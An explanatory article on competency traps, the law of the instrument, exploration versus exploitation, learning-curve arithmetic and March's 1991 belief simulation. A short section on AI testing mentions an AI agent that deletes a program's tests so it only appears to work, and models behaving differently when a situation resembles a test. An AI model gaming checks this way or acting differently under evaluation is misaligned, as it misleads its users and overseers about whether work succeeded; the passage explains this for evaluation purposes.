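# Competency traps and the law of the instrument in organizational learning

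## What a competency trap is, and how it differs from the law of the instrument

A competency trap occurs when an organization keeps using a worse way of working because practice has made it more effective, for now, than a better way that has had little practice. The idea comes from organizational learning, a branch of sociology and management research that studies how firms, armies and public agencies change what they do in response to experience. The law of the instrument, put forward by the philosopher Abraham Kaplan in the early 1960s, is the older and looser idea that people tend to formulate problems in ways that call for the techniques they already have. Both ideas describe a drawback of being good at something and are easy to confuse, but they have different causes and need different remedies.

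### Routines, targets and experience

Levitt and March (1988) defined the competency trap in *Organizational Learning*, a review of the research. They start from the premise that organizations act mostly by routine. They use "routine" broadly, to mean any rule, procedure, technology or shared belief through which an organization acts and which outlasts the people who follow it. A checklist is a routine, and so is a settled conviction about what customers want. When a situation comes up, members look for the procedure that fits it more often than they calculate consequences. Recruits learn routines through training and imitation, without learning about the events that produced them.

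As the term is used here, an organization learns when experience changes its routines, whether or not the change is an improvement. It can learn by trial and error, repeating routines that meet a target and dropping those that miss it. It can also learn by search, looking through a pool of alternatives and adopting a better one when it finds it. Both depend heavily on the target, the level of performance that counts as success. Levitt and March stress that organizations distinguish success from failure more sharply than they distinguish degrees of either. A routine that barely meets its target therefore looks much like one that easily exceeds it, and nobody has a pressing reason to look for something better.

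An organization that chooses between routines by their results can choose the worse one, because people get better at whatever they use. Suppose an office keeps its accounts in a spreadsheet and someone proposes a database. After ten years of practice, the staff can close the month in the spreadsheet in a day. The database would eventually let them do it in two hours, but the first attempt takes a week. The spreadsheet gives better results that month and again the next, when the staff have had another month's practice with it and none with the database. The monthly figures reflect both how good a procedure could become and how good the staff now are at it, and the office can't separate the two from the figures alone.

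Levitt and March say an organization falls into a competency trap when it gets good results from the worse of two procedures. It keeps using that procedure and improving at it, and gets too little practice with the better one for that one to be rewarding. Careful, hardworking people can fall into this trap because each choice is defensible on the evidence they have at the time.

They add some conditions. The danger is greatest where newer routines are better than older ones, as in a developing technology, because experience piles up on whatever came first. It shrinks when the gap in potential is large, since a much better newcomer can win even in clumsy hands. Speed of learning cuts both ways. An organization that switches quickly toward whichever routine currently looks best runs a higher risk of settling on the wrong one, while an organization that quickly becomes good at a new routine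 runs a lower risk. (Learning curves, which relate cost to cumulative output, make it possible to put numbers on this.)

### Why exploration tends to lose

March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, called the two sides of the office's choice exploitation and exploration, and the names stuck. Exploitation is using and refining what an organization already knows how to do, and March's examples include production, efficiency and execution. Exploration is looking for and trying things it does not yet know how to do, and his examples include experimentation and play. The office is exploiting when it cuts another hour from its spreadsheet work and exploring when it spends a week on the database instead.

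An organization needs both exploration and exploitation. One that only explores pays for experiments and drops them before they yield much, while one that only exploits gets stuck with whatever it happened to become good at. But the two compete for the same money and attention, and exploration is at a disadvantage. March observed that its returns are less certain, come later, and fall further from the people who do the exploring. They are uncertain because most new ideas are bad, and they come late because even a good new routine performs poorly until people have practiced it. They fall further away because other organizations can copy a successful discovery, while the one that ran the failed trials bears their whole cost. Similarly, within an organization, one department can spend a year on a trial whose benefit appears in another department's figures.

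Exploitation, the refinement of existing practices, produces results that are quick and easy to interpret, so an organization that divides its effort according to experience will learn to exploit. As it becomes more skilled at a practice, it is more likely to be rewarded for using it, so it uses the practice more and becomes more skilled still. March concluded that adaptive processes are "potentially self-destructive" and supported this with a simulation in which organizations ended up knowing less when their members adopted official beliefs too quickly.

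Levinthal and March (1993), in *The Myopia of Learning*, added a mechanism called learning substitution, which does harm before anyone compares the old routine with a new one. Several parts or levels of an organization can often relieve the same difficulty, so when one adapts, the pressure on the others goes away. Their simplest illustration is two drivers on a collision course. If one swerves first, the other doesn't need to react. Another is a defense manufacturer whose home market shrinks with the American military budget. Its operating managers keep sales up by finding foreign buyers for the same weapons, so their superiors don't see the falling sales that would have made them consider whether the firm should make something else. The operating managers also get better at adapting, while their superiors get no practice and do not improve.

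Levinthal and March argue that such mechanisms make learning short-sighted in three ways. First, organizations overlook the long run. Ford spent years lowering the cost of its Model T, then had to close the plant for a considerable period to change over to the Model A. Second, organizations overlook the larger system around them. A single firm often benefits from letting others explore and then copying what works, but if every firm does this, there is nothing left to copy. Third, organizations overlook failures. As people settle into work they are good at, they fail less often, and they carry the resulting confidence into areas where they have not earned it. Promotion makes this worse because it favors people with good records, which tend to reflect better-than-average luck. When a type of failure is very rare, such as a nuclear disaster, long experience may make people more confident while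 teaching them almost nothing.

The paper calls the self-reinforcing cycle of exploitation the success trap, and treats "competency trap" as another name for it. Rapidly rising aspirations can break the cycle, because performance that used to be satisfactory begins to look like failure. An exaggerated belief in what exploration will bring can also break it.

In the opposite cycle, the failure trap, an organization drops each new routine before it has had enough practice to make it work. Each routine performs badly at first because it is new, so the organization replaces it with another, which performs badly for the same reason. Expectations fall more slowly than they rise, so performance stays below the target and the search continues. The cycle can end if the organization finds an exceptionally good alternative or quickly lowers its expectations. Levinthal and March think the success trap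 is more common, but constant change is still a poor remedy for a competency trap, because an organization that replaces its methods every year has little chance to become good at any of them.

Waiting to learn until a new problem arrives is often sensible, but it fails when the time to respond is short. Organizations then have to draw on what they have already stored: contingency plans, specialists, contacts, and experience of related problems. Levinthal and March treat this as a problem of inventory. "By the time knowledge is needed, it is too late to gain it," they write, and before that time it is hard to specify which knowledge will be useful. Organizations therefore tend to store knowledge with an immediate use, because they can demonstrate its benefits, while they have to guess at the value of broader knowledge. An organization also needs some competence in an emerging field to judge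 how much the field matters, so one with no competence there is badly placed to decide whether to acquire any.

The 1988 and 1993 papers are based on earlier studies and simple models, and neither reports a new test of the idea. They make it plausible that skill crowds out learning, but finding out whether it did so in a particular organization requires studying that organization's history.

### Kaplan's hammer

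The law of the instrument began as a remark about scientists. In February 1962 Kaplan, then a professor of philosophy at the University of California, Los Angeles, gave a banquet speech to the American Educational Research Association. He urged researchers not to choose a method merely because it was handy or because they had trained in it, and he offered them a law: "Give a boy a hammer and everything he meets has to be pounded." A report of the speech, published that June, contains the earliest close match for the hammer proverb in Quote Investigator's *Mark Twain?*, a history of the saying. Kaplan repeated the law in his book *The Conduct of Inquiry* (1964) and concluded that scientists formulate problems in ways that require the techniques they are skilled in.

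Kaplan's version doesn't mention a nail, and the wording closest to today's comes from the psychologist Abraham Maslow's *The Psychology of Science* (1966). Maslow recalled an automatic car wash that cleaned cars beautifully but treated anything else that got into it as though it were a car. He supposed that a person whose only tool is a hammer must find it tempting "to treat everything as if it were a nail." Quote Investigator also records a joking version from 1967 by Lee Loevinger, a member of the US Federal Communications Commission, who proposed that the existence of a government agency proves that something needs regulating.

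Kaplan's law concerns how people describe a problem, while the competency trap concerns which routine gets rewarded. The boy in the proverb only needs to have the hammer; he has had no practice with it, and nobody is paying him by results. The staff in the office with the spreadsheet may describe their task perfectly well, agree that a database would suit it, try one for a month, and go back because the spreadsheet gave better figures. They are then in a competency trap, even though they never misdescribed the task. If the manager asks why customers are leaving and the staff respond by building a table of customers, that is the law of the instrument, and it could have happened in the week the spreadsheet arrived, before they had any practice with it.

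The way a firm is organized can create the same habit. Levinthal and March point out that, depending on how a firm is divided, its people will see the same slump as a problem of cutting costs or of raising revenue.

To identify a competency trap, an investigator would check the record of results, and above all whether the alternative did badly, or looked bad on paper, because the organization lacked practice with it. Evidence for the law of the instrument would instead be in the wording of the problem in research questions, memos and terms of reference, if that wording left out the part the tool could not address. An organization in a competency trap needs to protect the new routine long enough to become good at it, whereas one that has defined a problem to fit its tool needs someone with different training to restate the problem.

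In practice, the two reinforce each other. If people describe a task so that it covers only what their routine can do, the routine will keep meeting its target, and no failure will prompt a search for alternatives. The ideas also overlap somewhat. Levitt and March count beliefs and frameworks among routines, so a habitual way of describing problems is also something an organization can practice. Kaplan came close to describing the competency trap in a line from his book, reproduced in Goodreads' *The Conduct of Inquiry Quotes*. He wrote that training always produces some "trained incapacity," meaning that knowing how to do something makes it harder to learn to do it differently.

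Trying a familiar tool on a new problem is often the easiest way to find out whether it fits. The psychiatrist Kenneth Mark Colby, who was using computer programs to simulate neurosis, granted in 1963 that the computer program might be his field's current hammer, but insisted that nobody could judge its value from an armchair. The habit becomes a problem when people stop checking whether the tool fits.

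### Three tests

It is easy to accuse an organization of falling into a competency trap. Every organization does some things more than others, and hindsight will always turn up something it neglected. A case deserves the name only if it passes three tests:

1. The organization's skill at the routine grew through use.
2. A better alternative for the task existed.
3. The skill itself, and not orders, budgets or sound priorities, kept the organization from trying the alternative.

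A competency trap requires that skill grew through use, because the trap works as a loop in which use builds skill and skill leads to more use. An organization that hired all its experts last spring may be just as one-sided as the office with the spreadsheet, but its one-sidedness came from recruitment, since the loop has not had time to develop.

A competency trap implies a loss, so there must have been a better alternative. Without one, the organization has only specialized. Levitt and March explicitly say that specialization is an advantage as long as practice accumulates on the procedure with the highest potential. The two cases feel identical from inside, because in both people use what works, get better at it and lose interest in the rest. If the database would never have done the accounts any better, the office lost nothing by using the spreadsheet for ten years, and its refusal to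 experiment saved it a week. The alternative must also have been better for the task in question and available at the time, so a later invention does not count.

Levitt and March (1988) cite the QWERTY keyboard as a familiar example of a competency trap, following the economists Paul David and Brian Arthur, who had used it as a case of an inferior standard that survived. Liebowitz and Margolis, in *The Fable of the Keys*, reviewed the typing experiments, the ergonomic studies and the record of competition among early keyboards. They found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is worse than its best-known rival, the Dvorak layout, and concluded that it is about as good as any alternative. Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *QWERTY the search for optimality and IP complementarity*, also call its inferiority a misconception, which they say David's 1985 article helped to establish. If they are right, the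 skill of millions of typists does keep QWERTY in use, but this is not a competency trap because typists are not missing out on a better layout. Levitt and March's other familiar example, the gasoline engine, would need the same scrutiny.

Showing that skill was the cause is harder still, because other causes produce the same behavior. Economists have long explained established firms' reluctance to innovate by their incentives: a firm may hold back a new product because it would make the firm's own profitable product obsolete. Levinthal and March mention this explanation and distinguish their own from it. Under either explanation, the firm refines the old and neglects the new. One way to tell them apart is to imagine the firm equally practiced at both. It would then switch if it had been in a competency trap, but would still hold back if the economists were right about it. By the same test,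 an agency is not in a competency trap if its statute confines it to a single task or if it has correctly judged another task less urgent, because equal practice would not change what it does.

The causes are hard to separate. Levinthal and March note that success tends to bring the managers associated with it into positions of power. Those managers keep their power after the conditions that produced the success have gone, and they set the budgets. A budget that underfunds the alternative may therefore be an outside constraint or an indirect result of the old skill, and the only way to tell is to find out who set it and why.

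### Misuse and misalignment

Government institutes that test advanced AI models have two dangers to consider. One is misuse, in which a person intends harm and uses an AI system to do what they lack the ability to do alone. For example, a criminal might get a model to write the code for breaking into a hospital's network.

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues ends, or uses means, that its developers and users did not intend. This can happen without ill will on anyone's part. Suppose a programmer tells an AI agent to repair a program so that it passes its tests, and the agent deletes the tests. The programmer wanted a working program but got one that only appears to work.

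An evaluator testing for misuse mainly has to find out what a model can do when someone pushes it. Testing for misalignment means finding out what the model tends to do when it has a choice, and its behavior may change when a situation resembles a test. These are different skills, and an institute could have much of one and little of the other. That imbalance alone would not be a competency trap, for the reasons just given. But the inventory problem applies whatever the cause, because an institute that waits for a serious case of misalignment before building the expertise may have no time left to build it.

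## A worked model of two procedures

A learning curve puts numbers on the office's choice between its spreadsheet and the database. Research on the first such curves began in aircraft factories in the 1930s, where the labor that went into each airframe fell as the factory built more of them. Levitt and March give the formula as

C_n = C_1 × n^(−a)

where C_1 is the cost of the first use, C_n is the cost of the nth, and a sets how fast the cost falls. The formula fits production costs reasonably well for many products, firms and countries, though a varies a good deal between industries. Most studies credit cumulative output with more of the improvement than the scale of production or the experience of individual workers, so much of the skill seems to belong to the factory and not just to the people in it.

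Suppose the office often repeats a task. The first use of the spreadsheet took 100 minutes of staff time, and the first use of the database would take 80. For both, a is 0.3, so each doubling of experience cuts the time by about 19 percent. At equal experience, the database always takes 20 percent less time. But the office has already used the spreadsheet 100 times, and the task now takes about 25 minutes. If the staff switched to the database, the first use would take them 80 minutes instead of 25.

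| Uses since the switch | Database, this use | Spreadsheet, had the office kept it | Total extra cost of switching so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0 | 25.0 | 55 |
| 10 | 40.1 | 24.4 | 273 |
| 50 | 24.7 | 22.2 | 531 |
| 91 | 20.7 | 20.7 | 571 |
| 200 | 16.3 | 18.1 | 449 |
| 415 | 13.1 | 15.4 | −1 |

The database becomes cheaper per use at the 91st use, but its total extra cost is recovered only at about the 415th. The office reaches that point in less than two years if it does the task every working day, but in more than 34 years if it does the task once a month.

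A manager who reviews the trial after 50 uses will probably end it. The database has averaged 34 minutes a use, against 25 for the spreadsheet just before the switch, and the trial has taken almost nine hours more than continuing with the spreadsheet would have. But going back would now be a mistake. The office hasn't practised with the spreadsheet since the switch, so its next use would still take 25.0 minutes. The next use of the database would take 24.6, and that time is falling faster with practice than the spreadsheet's would. A manager who ends the trial has treated the time spent learning, which the office can't recover, as a permanent feature of the database.

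A fairer comparison would use the 50th use of each tool, which takes 24.7 minutes with the database and 30.9 with the spreadsheet. This requires records from when the spreadsheet was new, which few offices keep.

Refusing to switch is sensible if the office expects to do the task only 300 more times, because the spreadsheet then takes less time overall. Over 1,000 more uses, the database would save about 1,310 minutes, or 8 percent. Which procedure is better therefore depends partly on how many more times the office will do the task.

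### Changing the assumptions

If the first use of the database took 50 minutes instead of 80, the database would become faster than the spreadsheet at the 12th use and make up the extra time by the 33rd. It would then have the lower total time when the manager reviewed both procedures after 50 uses. Its first use has to take less than about 55 minutes for that to happen. An alternative that is 45 percent better at equal experience would just about pass the review, and one that is 20 or 30 percent better would fail.

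Faster learning within the new procedure also helps. If the first use still takes 80 minutes but a rises to 0.4 for the database alone, the database takes less time per use than the spreadsheet from the 21st use and has made up the extra time spent on earlier uses by the 72nd. After 50 uses, the manager would still see a higher average for the database, about 26 minutes against 23.5 for the spreadsheet over the same period, even though the latest database use took only 17.

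Speed in switching between procedures has the opposite effect. Suppose the office starts with no experience of either, and a server failure adds 30 minutes to its first use of the database. That first use takes 110 minutes, compared with 100 for the spreadsheet. An office that immediately switches to whichever has been faster will choose the spreadsheet, get better at it, and never see a reason to go back to the database. An office that tries each ten times before choosing will have spent about 650 minutes on the spreadsheet and 550 on the database, including the failure, and will choose the database.

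Running a small trial alongside the old procedure avoids much of the initial cost but may never produce a favorable result. With the original numbers, the database is cheaper per use only when the office has used it at least (80/100)^(1/0.3), or 0.475, times as often as the spreadsheet. If the office gives the database less than about 32 percent of the work, it will look more expensive throughout the trial. At 10 percent of the work, an alternative would ever look cheaper only if it cost about half as much as the old procedure at equal experience.

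### What the early simulations found

Researchers had already simulated the office's two kinds of learning, choosing between procedures and improving at the chosen one, in the 1980s. Levitt and March cite one of these simulations, by Herriott, Levinthal and March (1985), for the opposite effects of speed that the office example reproduces.

The earlier model comes from Levinthal and March (1981), *A model of adaptive organizational search*. That paper uses "technology" to mean any fairly stable way in which an organization deals with its surroundings, including its norms and its base of political support, according to a passage quoted in Garcia and Nair's *Allocation of resources in exploration and exploitation of technologies*. In the model, an organization can refine the technology it has or search for a new one. It revises its beliefs by moving them a fraction of the way toward the latest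 result. In *From Arms to Trees*, Levinthal (2021) credited the model with showing that learning which action to take while also learning how to carry it out can lead to a competency trap, as it does in the table above.

In models in this tradition, search usually depends on a target. Results below the target lead the organization to search for something new, and results above it encourage the organization to carry on and refine what it already does (Baumann, Eggers and Stieglitz, *Regulating Organizational Search*). If the office's target were 30 minutes, the spreadsheet would meet it from the 56th use onward, and the staff would have no reason to look at databases. Levitt and March report, from both the 1981 and 1985 papers, that when every firm in an industry sets its target at the industry average, some firms are likely to stay above target and others below it for long periods. The firms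 above target then have little prompting to search.

Baumann and colleagues simulated firms that compare their own business units with one another. In such a firm, there is always a leading unit that keeps refining its method and a trailing one that searches for alternatives. The comparison also keeps units from abandoning a method too soon because of a few bad results. In the office example, one branch could stay with the spreadsheet while another learned the database. This works less well when conditions change quickly, because the leading unit can remain satisfied with its lead while its results get worse.

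Not all simulations show that sticking to refinement hurts a firm. Garcia and Nair modeled factories that compete for customers, half of whom buy only new kinds of product and half only improved versions of existing ones. In a market of ten factories, one that put everything into refinement kept a steady share of about 10 percent, equal to an even split, while its best rival reached about 15 percent. A factory that put everything into new products averaged about 4 percent. They concluded that their results did not support the claim that firms must balance the two to survive. But a firm in a competency trap can easily survive while doing worse than it could have.

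### When early bad luck is never corrected

An organization can also reject a better method without being especially good at the old one. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and then avoided cold ones too. People who have a bad early experience with an option stop choosing it, so they get no further results that could show them they were wrong, while people who overrate an option keep choosing it and discover their mistake. Denrell and March proposed this as another explanation for risk aversion and resistance to change, which observers usually attribute to character or culture.

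In a small example where skill has no effect, an old method always takes 25 minutes. A new one takes 15 or 30 minutes with equal probability, so it averages 22.5 and is better. Offices try the new method and keep it as long as it has averaged 25 minutes or less so far.

In half of the offices, the new method takes 30 minutes on the first use, and they drop it. The other half start 10 minutes ahead of the old method, and each later bad result cuts that lead by 5 minutes, so three in a row would make them give up too. If p is the probability that an office eventually drops the new method, then p = ½ + ½p³, because after a lucky start the office has to lose a net 5 minutes three times. The solution that applies here is about 0.62, so roughly 62 percent of offices abandon the better method and never learn of the mistake.

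Organizations rarely avoid an option so completely. A firm that thinks poorly of one university's graduates may still hire a few when it can't fill its posts from the university it prefers. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, proved that the bias survives in such cases. In his example, an option's true average payoff is zero. A learner samples it twice, then ten more times if the average of those two results is positive but only once more if it is negative.

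Suppose the first two results average +1. They add up to 2, and the ten further results average zero in expectation, so the expected final average is 2/12, or about 0.17. If the first two average −1, only one further result dilutes them, and the expected final average is −2/3. Good and bad starts are equally likely, but the bad ones leave a larger mark. With k results at first, then h after a good start and l after a bad one, the expected error is

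−σ√k (h − l) / [√(2π) (k + l)(k + h)]

where σ is the standard deviation of the payoffs, a measure of how much they vary. With σ = 1, the learner's final average is −0.14 in expectation, and about 59 percent of learners end up with a negative one. The error grows in proportion to σ.

Denrell then showed that the error runs in the same direction with other numbers and with payoffs that do not follow a bell curve, as long as a better first impression always leads to a larger second sample. The error disappears with enough further samples, but an organization may decide well before then. Giving small samples less weight only partly solves the problem. Learners who do so by Bayes' rule, the standard method of updating probabilities, are right on average as a group. But in the case Denrell analyzed, where payoffs and prior beliefs both follow bell curves, most of them still end up with an estimate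 below the average for such options.

Evidence for the effect goes beyond simulation. Denrell cites good experimental support in individuals, and a study of company executives whose risk-taking the effect can explain. It is also a rival explanation for an apparent competency trap, because an organization may avoid a new routine after a few unlucky results rather than because it is skilled at the old one. The effect and the trap also reinforce each other. In the office, the first results with the database are poor even without bad luck, because the staff are beginners, and a manager who takes those results as evidence about the database will stop using it and so learn nothing more about it.

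### How patient to be

In a competency trap, an organization persists with a poor option, whereas the hot stove effect leads it to give up on a good one. Levinthal and Schliesmann (2025), in *Cautious Exploitation*, asked how an organization should learn when it can make both errors.

In each of 100 periods, the simulated organization chooses one of 100 options. Each option succeeds with a fixed probability that the organization doesn't know, and these probabilities average one half. The organization starts by rating every option at 0.5. After a success, it moves its rating of the chosen option a fraction φ of the way toward 1, and after a failure, the same fraction of the way toward 0. A second setting, τ, controls how often it chooses an option other than the one it rates highest. At τ = 0, it always chooses the highest-rated option.

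The value of φ determines how much one failure lowers an option's rating. If an option is rated 0.8 and φ is 0.5, a single failure cuts its rating to 0.4. This is below the rating of options the organization has never tried, so at τ = 0 the organization abandons the option. If φ is 0.1, the first failure lowers the rating only to 0.72, and it takes five failures in a row to bring the rating below 0.5.

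The best combination was slow revision of beliefs (φ = 0.1) with no deliberate exploration (τ = 0), which Levinthal and Schliesmann call cautious exploitation. It earned about 21 percent less than an organization that always picked the best option. Slow revision with the most exploration they tested earned about 44 percent less, and very fast revision earned about 32 percent less at any level of exploration.

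Cautious organizations won because once they had an option in the top tenth, they almost never left it. The slow learners that explored most stayed with such an option from one period to the next only about 5 percent of the time. Cautious organizations tried only seven or eight of the 100 options, though, and the best they found was typically around the 90th percentile, while more exploratory ones got close to the 99th. The cautious ones were also more likely to stay with a mediocre option.

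This finding challenges the usual advice to explore more, but it depends on noisy results. When Levinthal and Schliesmann let each option show its true value on the first try, a moderate amount of exploration did best. An organization that always chose the option it rated highest settled on the first one that beat its initial expectation of 0.5. When payoffs changed over time, faster revision helped by only about one percentage point, even in the most turbulent setting.

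The model leaves out the office's learning curve, since its options do not yield better results with practice. Levinthal had made this point in 2021 about such models in general, which economists call bandit models after slot machines. They track what an organization believes about its options, but not how good it has become at using them. He added that they also assume an option passed over today will still be available tomorrow, which is often untrue in business.

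Only half of this advice applies to the office. Patience with a new method after poor early results is even more valuable when practice will improve those results. But always choosing the option that currently looks best would keep the office from ever starting on the database. To switch, it has to deliberately accept a period of worse results, based on an estimate of how well the database could eventually work.

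### The typewriter keyboard and the second test

In the worked example, everyone knows that the database is 20 percent cheaper at equal experience. In real cases, people usually disagree about whether the alternative is better, as Liebowitz and Margolis did when they challenged the keyboard example.

The keyboard can still be used as an example of how history can settle a standard, but that is a different claim, because it explains only why a standard persists. Levitt and March argued more broadly that competency traps turn "almost chance actions based on small differences" into stable arrangements, so efficiency alone often can't explain what organizations end up using. That could be true of QWERTY even if the two layouts are equally good.

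The second test, that a better alternative existed, can be hard to pass even when one did. Suppose a rival keyboard were 5 percent better than QWERTY and typing followed the office's learning curve. A typist would need about 84 percent as much practice on it as on QWERTY before it felt faster, and few people would get that far. An experiment could also easily miss such a small advantage because typists differ so much from one another. A keyboard that halved the effort would feel faster after about a tenth as much practice, and typists would probably switch. Competency traps are therefore most likely to last when the alternative is only slightly better, which is also when the loss is hardest to prove.

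The most useful evidence comes from people whose experience is not lopsided. An investigator can train beginners on both methods for the same length of time, or examine the results of another organization that has practiced the alternative for years.

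## March's 1991 simulation of an organization and its members

The example of the office with the spreadsheet and the database treats the office as a single learner. A real organization has many members who disagree, and it has official beliefs that it expects newcomers to absorb. March simulated how members' beliefs and official beliefs shape each other over time. His model deals with a problem related to competency traps, in which an organization can no longer correct a mistake because everyone in it has come to agree. It isn't strictly a model of a competency trap, because nobody in it improves through practice.

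### The rules of the model

The model represents reality as 30 dimensions, each set at random to 1 or −1. One might stand for whether customers care more about price or quality. Each of the organization's 50 members has a belief about every dimension: 1, −1, or 0 for no opinion. The three values are equally likely at first, so members begin with an average of 10 dimensions right, 10 wrong and 10 blank. The organization also has a code, meaning the official beliefs in its rules, procedures and training. The code starts at 0 on every dimension.

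Two kinds of learning take place in each period:

1. Members learn from the code. Wherever the code has an opinion and a member's belief differs from it, the member adopts the code's belief with probability p1. March calls this process socialization. Where the code is 0, members keep the beliefs they have.
2. The code learns from the members who are right on more dimensions than it is. On each dimension, the program finds the majority view within this better-informed group. If the code differs from that view, it stays unchanged with probability (1 − p2)^k, where k is the number in the group who disagree with the code minus the number who agree.

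A higher p2 therefore makes the code learn faster, and so does a larger majority.

Neither the members nor the code can check a belief against reality. Reality only determines who counts as better informed, but that is enough for knowledge to grow. The luckiest of the 50 members will typically start with about 16 of the 30 dimensions right. The code can do much better, because it can take its beliefs on different dimensions from different members. Chanda, Ray and Mckelvey (2018) rebuilt the model in *The Continuum Conception of Exploration and Exploitation* and found that with mostly slow-learning members, the code ended up right on more than 80 percent of dimensions, or over 24.

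Learning stops when the code and all the members agree on everything. Some of their shared beliefs may be wrong, and these errors remain if nothing disturbs the organization from outside.

### One belief, worked by hand

Suppose reality is 1 on some dimension and the code is −1. Seven members have more accurate beliefs overall than the code does. Five of them believe 1 on this dimension and two believe −1, so k, the difference, is 3. If p2 is 0.5, the code stays wrong in that period with probability 0.5³, or 0.125, and is corrected with probability 0.875. If p2 is 0.1, the probability of correction is only about 0.27.

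Meanwhile, members are adopting the code's error. If the code does not change for five periods, a member who starts with the correct belief, 1, keeps it with probability (1 − p1)^5, which is 59 percent when p1 is 0.1 and 0.001 percent when p1 is 0.9. Of 20 such members, about 12 would still believe 1 in the slow organization. In the fast one, the chance that even one of them would is about 1 in 5,000. Once no member believes 1, no majority can move the code back.

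Slow learning also delays members in adopting the code's correct beliefs, because p1 is the same whether the code is right or wrong. When p1 is 0.1, it takes nearly seven periods for half of those who disagree with the code to adopt its belief.

### Fast learners and slow learners

March ran the simulation 80 times for each combination of settings. Organizations ended up with by far the most knowledge when members learned slowly from the code and the code learned quickly from them. When members learned quickly, a slow code did better than a fast one, probably because fast learners all adopt whatever the code picks up first, which makes a fast code's early errors permanent.

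Groups that combined fast learners (p1 = 0.9) with slow learners (p1 = 0.1) did better than groups in which everyone learned at the mixed group's average rate. Much of the difference arises because more dissenting beliefs survive in a mixed group. If everyone's p1 is 0.5, about 3 percent of dissenting beliefs survive five periods in which the code does not change. If half the members have a p1 of 0.9 and half have 0.1, the average is still 0.5, but about 30 percent survive, nearly all of them among the slow learners.

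Slow learning mostly benefited other members. After 20 periods, fast learners knew more if they had slow learners around them, but slow learners gained nothing from having fast ones around. The slow learners supplied most of the improvements to the code, and the fast learners adopted them sooner. March pointed out that nobody has an obvious reason to learn slowly when others are learning fast. If members choose their own pace, the organization may end up with too few slow learners.

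### Recruits who know less

March then added turnover by giving every member a probability p3, in each period, of leaving and being replaced by a recruit with random beliefs. Members' average knowledge fell, because recruits knew less than the people they replaced. The code's knowledge also fell if members learned slowly from it, but if they learned quickly, its knowledge after 20 periods was higher with moderate turnover than with none.

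Recruits who know less than the code can still help improve it. Suppose the code is right on 24 dimensions and wrong on 6. A veteran who has absorbed the whole code is wrong on the same 6, so the code can't learn anything from that veteran. A recruit starts with about 10 dimensions right, which is too few to join the better-informed group, but about two of those 10 are among the 6 that the code has wrong. With p1 at 0.9, the recruit gives up nine-tenths of all disagreements with the code in the first period, including those where the recruit is right. Occasionally, the recruit keeps one correct belief that the code lacks and drops all the mistaken beliefs that conflict with the code. The recruit is then right on 25 dimensions, and the code can learn something that no veteran knew.

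Each recruit has only about a 4 percent chance of this, but with turnover of 10 percent, five recruits arrive every period, so it happens about once every five periods. If p1 is 0.1, a recruit takes about 22 periods to give up as many disagreements, and at the same turnover about nine in ten recruits would have left by then. This is why turnover and slow socialization work badly together, although each is useful alone.

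Recruits help only because their beliefs differ from the code's, so one who already shares all 30 of them contributes no more than a veteran would. March noted that hiring people whose beliefs were closer to the code's, even if not identical, would make turnover much less useful for exploration. An agency that hires from one training program, or picks candidates who will fit in, can therefore replace its staff constantly and still hear nothing new. As an example of useful ignorance, March cited the scientist Michael Polanyi, who believed he would never have conceived one of his theories if he had known more about what physicists were doing at the time.

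### When reality changes

When March let reality change over time, the organization needed turnover to keep the code's knowledge above chance. Each dimension of reality had a 2 percent chance of flipping in each period (p4 = 0.02), and p1 and p2 were both 0.5. Without turnover, the code's knowledge rose to a moderate level, fell to the level of chance and then varied randomly, because the members and the code had all come to agree on an outdated description of reality. At that rate of change, a code that has stopped learning loses half of its advantage over chance in about 17 periods. With 10 percent turnover, the code's knowledge stayed at a moderate level.

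Both remedies are hard on someone. Turnover removes experienced people, and slow socialization leaves newcomers ignorant for longer of things the organization already knows. In a changing world, the best position for an individual is a permanent post in an organization where other people come and go. March expected members to press for exactly that, seeking tenure for themselves while restricting it for others. (A separate unit for new work can also shelter disagreement, but this model has no units.)

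### Coming first and avoiding last

In March's second model, organizations compete for rank. Each organization's result is drawn at random from its own bell curve. Practice usually raises the curve's average and narrows its spread, because people who have learned a technique make fewer mistakes and depart from it less often. The higher average improves an organization's chance of coming first, but the narrower spread can reduce it.

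If practice raises an organization's average performance by half a standard deviation and halves its standard deviation, while its rivals stay the same, its chance of outperforming them all depends heavily on how many there are.

| Number of rivals | Chance of either place if all were alike | Practiced organization comes first | Practiced organization comes last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 33% |
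| 9 | 10% | 9.9% | 0.3% |
| 99 | 1% | 0.06% | less than 0.0001% |

When an organization has only one rival, only average performance affects its chance of winning. With nine rivals, the higher average and narrower spread that come from practice almost exactly cancel out. With 99, practice cuts the chance of winning to about 1 in 1,700, because winning a large contest usually takes an exceptionally good performance, which a practiced organization almost never has.

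For the same reason, March suggested that several independent projects may produce a winner more often than one well-coordinated project, even if their average result is worse. Competitors with low averages also have reason to take risks, which can force stronger ones to do the same. Rivalry for first place can therefore keep competitors exploring when experience alone would have led them to stop.

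The last column of the table matters more for a body whose job is to prevent disasters. A dam inspectorate gains nothing from a record year, and the public will judge it by its worst day. March's general rule is that variability helps in a contest for high positions and hurts in one to avoid low positions. Variability also hurts when there are no rivals and the danger is falling below a fixed threshold. Suppose a disaster is any result more than three standard deviations below the usual average, which happens 0.13 percent of the time. A new method that raises the average by a tenth of a standard deviation but widens the spread by a fifth would increase that to 0.49 percent. An inspectorate that refuses to try such a method on a working dam isn't in a competency trap, because the new method is worse for its task.

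That defense of caution has a weak point, because March stressed that the outcome depends on how knowledge changes each end of the curve, and practice with common faults may do little to help with rare ones. The inspectorate's beliefs about what makes a dam fail can also go out of date, as the code's did when reality changed, and reliable procedures won't reveal that this has happened. The two models are compatible if the inspectorate keeps its procedures steady at the dam and experiments in exercises and reviews, where a bad result harms nobody.

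### Rebuilding the model

March's article doesn't fully describe the program that produced its results. Chanda and Miller (2019), in *Replicating agent-based models*, found disparities between the article and the program. They recommend that researchers first rebuild a model from its published description and only then consult the original program to explain any differences. Rerunning the original program will reproduce the published results, including any effect of steps that the article doesn't mention.

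Chanda and colleagues worked from March's article, ran each experiment 10,000 times, and reproduced his main findings. Slow socialization again led to more knowledge, and mixed groups again did better than uniform ones. When they later obtained March's program, they found several undocumented steps, which they considered inconsistent with his theory. Leaving those steps out changed the numbers only slightly.

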